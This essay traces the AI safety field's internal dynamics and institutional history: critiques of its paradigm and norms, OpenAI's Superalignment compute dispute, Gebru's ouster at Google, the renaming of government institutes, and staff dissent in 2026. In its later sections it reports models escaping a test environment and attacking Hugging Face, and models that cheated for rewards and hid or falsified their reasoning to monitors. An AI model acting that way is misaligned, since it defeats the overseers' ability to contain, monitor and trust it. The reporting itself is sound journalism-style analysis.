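Richard Ngo, who joined the field some years after its founders, finds that his most insightful conversations are still with people who were there at the beginning. He suggests this may be because newcomers work within the founders' paradigm. The founders would then look brilliant because they handle their own ideas better than anyone else can, until someone starts a new paradigm, as in Kuhn's account. Ngo also offers other explanations, including that effective altruism changed the kind of person who joined, and he admits that he may just be pessimistic.

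The replies to Ngo include anecdotal evidence on both sides. One commenter knew of about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full-time on AI safety. The commenter took this as a sign that people had picked up the idea from each other rather than working it out for themselves, which supports Ngo. Another commenter had held retreats for about sixty people in 2022 and 2023 and thought that only two of them clearly understood the field's core ideas. If that is typical, the founders' paradigm can hardly be limiting newcomers' thinking, since most of them never learned it.

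The field has changed direction at least once. Yudkowsky's institute worked on abstract mathematics, whereas most safety researchers today run experiments on language models. Ngo calls this newer approach a "half-paradigm" and credits it to Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and a few others. *What just happened?*, a critical history by an insider, in effect complains that the field was too easy to redirect. It describes a similar development, which it calls "pragmatic alignment", and argues that this work helped the three leading AI companies build more capable systems, so that the distinction between alignment and ordinary AI research lost most of its meaning.

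Both complaints could be right if the field accommodates whoever offers models, jobs and money but is slow to respond to criticism. Before the Future Fund existed, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper that criticised the methods of research on existential risk. They said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, partly because people disagreed about whether they should publish it and whether donors would stop funding them. This is their own account, and they did publish the paper. But when a few donors support most of a field, critics can worry about their next grant even if nobody threatens them.

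AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't think the field is on track to solve alignment, or that current projects cover the plausible approaches well. They also accurately predicted their colleagues' views of the various approaches, so a false belief that their colleagues are satisfied doesn't seem to explain why they keep quiet. A more likely reason is that the existing approaches come with mentors, colleagues and salaries.

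Preferences about methods can be just as persistent. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human subjects, such as experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Researchers from every background thought such studies useful, but technical researchers valued them less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". About 70% of those surveyed worked in academia, so machine-learning researchers probably brought these preferences from mainstream computer science when they joined AI safety, rather than picking them up from the forums.

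Some people now want the field to adopt formal standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide that conferences, funders and laboratories could use. One principle calls for independent verification of important claims. The code also allows researchers to disclose findings in stages, because a full description of how to break a model's safeguards could help attackers. Navaie claims that following the code would make it easier for outsiders to check the evidence, but not that it would make an AI system safe.

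To show the need for it, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample. When a search finds no cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% range that Navaie uses is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For ten papers that is 3.84/13.84, or about 28%, so even if more than a quarter of alignment papers had such a check, a sample of this size might include none of them.

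Most good papers would also fail this test, because a paper that reports a new result can cite a replication only if somebody repeated the work before it came out, which is rare in any field. It would be more informative to take alignment papers from a few years ago, count how many of their main results other teams have since confirmed, and do the same for ordinary machine learning.

Navaie expects adoption to be difficult because a laboratory that follows the code alone would publish more slowly than its competitors. Funders could change this by requiring everyone they support to follow the code. The concentration of money in a few hands makes criticism risky, but it would make this reform easier.

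### Outsiders of another kind

Researchers with concerns other than human extinction have also felt pushed out of mainstream AI, which suggests that the subject of extinction is not the only cause. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe a similar experience in *Abstracted Away*. All three are graduate students trained in computer science who study how AI harms disadvantaged groups. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of conversation about feeling out of place among AI researchers, looked for common themes, and wrote three accounts in a shared voice.

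In one account, students in an introductory data science course had to delete the patients whose data were furthest from the norm, then predict insurance risk from the remaining medical records. Raman and colleagues realised that the deleted patients included people like themselves. A discussion question asked students to think about who was being removed, but an automatic grader marked the work and the instructions didn't change. The final project ranked students on a leaderboard. Like the safety researchers, Raman and colleagues had a concern that no score measured. They also had trouble finding mentors, and felt better once they found a community that took them seriously.

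Three people who chose to study their own alienation can't show how common it is, and many students may have had no objection to the assignment. But the special issue that published Ahmed and colleagues' paper is a second example. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had assembled it from papers about power in the AI industry that were hard to get published. Reviewers elsewhere had objected that such papers were too negative about the community. Burrell and Metcalf had the contributors review one another's work, and Metcalf was proud of how supportive the process was. Critics of AI safety's insularity had responded to rejection much as the safety community had, by relying on sympathetic readers.

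The barrier therefore doesn't seem specific to existential risk. Mainstream AI research has trouble accommodating many questions that it can't turn into a score, whether about insurance models or superintelligence. But Raman and colleagues are still at universities, and they published at a conference on AI and ethics that AAAI helps run. AI safety researchers moved much further from academia, probably in part because donors would pay them to.

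## Case reports from companies and governments

By the 2020s, many AI safety researchers worked at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. These companies gave them access to models and computing power that no university could offer. Researchers there also had a chance to steer an organisation building advanced AI, a chance the field's founders had never had.

Most of what outsiders know about such attempts comes from people who resigned, lost a dispute or talked anonymously to a journalist. Someone who quietly persuades an executive to delay a model has little reason to publicise it, and may have signed an agreement not to. The reports are therefore more useful for learning how attempts can fail than for estimating how often they do.

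### The departures that led to Anthropic

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders said they wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money from it. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the original aim as building advanced AI responsibly. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders added a for-profit arm, because training large models cost more than donors would give, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept formal control.

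Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, Chris Olah and several other former colleagues. In public the parting was friendly. OpenAI said the group planned a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since denied that they left over the Microsoft deal. In a 2024 interview he said it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

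Amodei was one of the most senior people at OpenAI and had helped lead its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. If he thought starting a new company was more promising than changing OpenAI, a junior researcher could hardly expect to achieve more from within. His choice fits structural inertia theory, which predicts that change comes mainly from new organisations. But OpenAI's forecast about products was wrong. Anthropic now sells its models to businesses around the world, and in 2026 it sold shares to the public.

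### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its most ambitious commitment to safety research after those departures. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, with the goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had earlier built the gridworld tests at DeepMind. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

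That wording is ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total capacity then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. Although the promise sounded like 20% of the company's computing, OpenAI could have kept it by giving safety research 80 units (about 5%) under the first reading, or 20 units (about 1%) under the second.

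The team did publish one well-known experiment, in December 2023. People who supervise a superhuman AI will be less capable than it is, so the researchers imitated this by having a weak model teach a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as good as GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than its teacher on language tasks, and with some adjustments it came close to GPT-3.5. The method worked less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

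According to Kahn's sources, a lack of chips prevented the team's more ambitious work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Half a dozen people told Kahn that managers routinely refused the team's requests and that the team never got close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

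Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting chips started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that person is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder who led the team, couldn't get it the chips the company had promised.

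The dismissal also showed that the non-profit board had less authority over OpenAI than it appeared to have on paper, because a board can't exercise control if nearly all the staff are prepared to leave. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, and said it did so because he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not cite a dispute about safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares soon at a high price, signed a letter calling for his return, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reports that people with technology and business backgrounds then replaced the mostly technical and academic board members who had removed him.

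Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company disbanded the team of about 25 after ten months and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Computing's *OpenAI prioritising 'shiny products' over safety, says departing researcher* quotes him as saying that much more effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring.

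Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and defended their strategy in a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They pointed out that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks, and they wanted to learn about safety mostly by rigorously testing models under development. This is a respectable position, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had won over machine-learning researchers with a similar one. But the statement didn't answer Leike's complaint about chips. Its emphasis on testing is also somewhat at odds with the company's announcement ten months earlier that existing alignment techniques would not work on superintelligence and that new breakthroughs were needed.

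Others who left spoke more kindly of OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AI, though he soon started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another co-founder, joined Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, but said that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Such statements are hard to weigh, because departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company stood to lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it.

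The promise applied to work on the problem, not only to the team, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. A defender could therefore argue that OpenAI has not yet broken the promise, but only because it was too vague to enforce.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company also closed the team he led, which had advised it on how ready it and the world were for advanced AI.

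OpenAI reorganised its safety teams twice more in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI had now made safety staff report to a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

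OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Constantin notes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but thinks no single group now sees all the risks together.

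Putting safety under research could weaken safety work, because the person who decides what to train also decides how much safety work is enough. It could also help, because safety staff with no say over training can only object once a model exists. An organisation chart can't show which happened. Figures on how often safety staff delayed or changed a model before and after the move would be more informative, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

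OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection. The company keeps models in sealed environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them. OpenAI clearly does a lot of safety work, much more than when it had no dangerous models. But its safety researchers have repeatedly failed to keep a unit with its own leader, staff and budget that can set its own agenda.

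### Google and the Gebru paper

Google's best-known dispute was about harms that already existed. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, whose stated task was to study the social effects of AI, including Google's own. They wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. They argued that training these models uses a lot of energy, that the models absorb prejudices from unchecked text, and that readers may mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

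In November a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. He also said the team had sent it for review a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks. Members of Gebru's team answered that nearly half of all papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. More than two thousand Google employees signed a letter in protest. Google's chief executive apologised for how the episode had made people feel, and the company promised to change some of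 its procedures. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant work, but that is a common fault, and referees usually deal with it by asking for another paragraph. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference in March 2021, so the omission was evidently not serious enough to prevent publication. Late submission is also a weak reason if the company usually overlooked it. The paper's subject is therefore the most likely reason for the unusual treatment, though only the people who made the decision know.

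Gebru later set up an independent research institute with money from foundations. Like Amodei, she ended up pursuing her aims in a new organisation, though he had left by choice and she had not.

### Publication review

Companies have good reasons to review papers before publication, since a paper may reveal trade secrets or private data, or explain how to misuse a model. Former staff complain that companies also review papers to protect their image. One former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

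Another former OpenAI researcher said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect," and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The double standard resembles boundary work, but in these reports it comes mainly from non-scientists protecting the company's sales and reputation rather than a field's standing.

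The practice seems to have become stricter as the companies began to sell products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but expected this to be harder now. Transformer dates the change at both OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022.

The number of papers a company blocks would understate the effect. The former employee asked why anyone would put time into a project they don't expect to get cleared. If researchers can guess which topics will cause trouble, reviewers need to reject very little, and outsiders will see neither a paper nor a rejection. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether a company's research found no problem or nobody looked.

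### Governments rename their institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that companies could not "mark their own homework". Elected politicians had authority over both institutes, and new governments renamed them in 2025.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would start a team with the interior ministry to work on criminal misuse. He also said its work wouldn't change. Critics saw the new name as a sign that ministers no longer cared about AI's effects on society.

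Kyle's assurance has held up fairly well on the founders' question. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million programme to fund alignment research, including work on how people can keep control of very capable systems. People who wanted the institute to study discrimination lost most from the change. Calling the subject "security" narrowed it towards the catastrophic risks that AI safety had started with.

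The American institute changed more. It began within a standards agency, on a budget of only $10 million. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security for far too long. Its new duties included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In one of its first large published evaluations, it judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be less capable and less secure than American ones.

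But it kept testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment for a decade, was still its head of safety in late 2025. In October 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name omitted "safety" and included "super intelligence", a term that AI researchers once found embarrassing.

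Both institutes kept their tests, apparently because the tests were also useful for national security, so neither is an example of politicians simply ending safety work. The American institute's independence is more doubtful, since it now judges American companies' models and also promotes those companies' interests abroad.

### MIRI and DeepMind change course

MIRI, which had already turned from building advanced AI to making it safe, changed course again in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that further AI development would by default lead to human extinction. In January 2024 they announced that MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication. They wanted an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than people until scientists understood it much better. The researchers who did MIRI's mathematical work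 left to continue it elsewhere, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI changed course without a public fight. The people who had founded and led the institute were the ones who changed their minds. It had no product to sell and relied on donations, mostly from people who cared about the same risk, so it could lose its research staff without losing its income. The ease of the change doesn't show that it was right, and other alignment researchers think MIRI gave up on technical work too soon.

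Google DeepMind's retreat from some of its interpretability work is more surprising, because it happened inside one of the world's largest companies. Its researchers had put much effort into sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each part will stand for a concept people recognise. In March 2025 the team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect users with harmful intentions. A much simpler method, which uses a single direction in the network's activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, did better, including on kinds of request that weren't in its training data.

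The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year its leader, Neel Nanda, argued for choosing interpretability projects by whether they help with a practical problem. This is how scientists are supposed to respond to a disappointing result. The change was also easy to make, because the researchers kept their jobs and could still use most of their skills, and no other part of Google had to give anything up.

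### Size, revenue or leadership?

| Case | Size of the unit that had to change | Cost to the business | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Whole company, about 770 people | Chips that products also needed | Executives | Team closed after ten months |
| Google, language-model paper | One large research division | Criticism of a product technology | Executives | Two team leaders out, paper published anyway |
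| British institute | A government institute | None | Ministers | New name, narrower subject, testing continued |
| American institute | A small government office | None | Ministers' equivalents in the cabinet | New name and new duties, testing continued |
| MIRI | A small non-profit | None | Its founder and other leaders | Policy and publicity replaced most research |
| DeepMind, interpretability | One team in a very large company | Close to none | The team's leader | Dropped a favoured method |

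How quickly a research team can change direction depends more on the size of the group that has to agree than on the size of the company. Google has far more employees than OpenAI, but Nanda's team at DeepMind changed direction quickly because it could change its methods without asking the rest of Google. At OpenAI, Leike needed chips that other parts of the company wanted.

The outcome matches what leaders wanted in every row of the table, but partly because being in charge almost guarantees getting what you want. OpenAI in November 2023 is the informative exception. The board was formally in charge but lost because the staff and investors opposed it. Why leaders want what they want is a more useful question, and revenue seems to be a large part of the answer. Both failed attempts would have required a company to give up something it was selling or planning to sell.

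OpenAI changed in about eight years from a non-profit laboratory that promised to ignore financial returns to a company with one of the most popular products in the world. Hannan and Freeman would have expected such a change to an organisation's core to be dangerous, but OpenAI prospered. It was easy to redirect toward products and hard to redirect toward safety, so inertia can't be the main obstacle. Customers and investors pay for a shift toward products, but only a few donors and governments have paid for a shift toward safety.

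Revenue can't explain everything either. OpenAI was earning little when Amodei left, though by then it had taken investment from Microsoft and begun selling access to GPT-3. Six cases that became known for different reasons also can't separate three causes that tend to occur together. The best test would be a company that earned billions and still gave its safety staff a veto, but outsiders might never hear about a veto that worked smoothly.

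### The staff dissent of 2026

Six years after the Anthropic founders left OpenAI, employees at both companies were having a similar argument with their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. They had also become better at cheating for rewards, and some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to the people monitoring them.

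The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff who understood the possible consequences of a release feared executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Outsiders rarely hear about such decisions, and they heard about this one only because a reporter was asking about dissent.

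Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Satisfied employees also have less reason to call a journalist. But more than two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and the companies did not deny that the debates were happening.

Also unlike in the 2024 dispute, the leaders now publicly agree with much of what the worried employees say. Amodei has written about pacing the development of frontier models, and Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Altman called Pachocki's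 proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Agreement among a company's leaders may still not be enough, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors, who can then build the model it was worried about. Employees who persuade Anthropic to slow down would still need somebody to persuade OpenAI, Google and the leading Chinese laboratories. Pachocki said that OpenAI would hold back on its own if it had to, but that one company could not solve the problem and governments would have to coordinate. MIRI's leaders had reached much the same conclusion about governments three years earlier.
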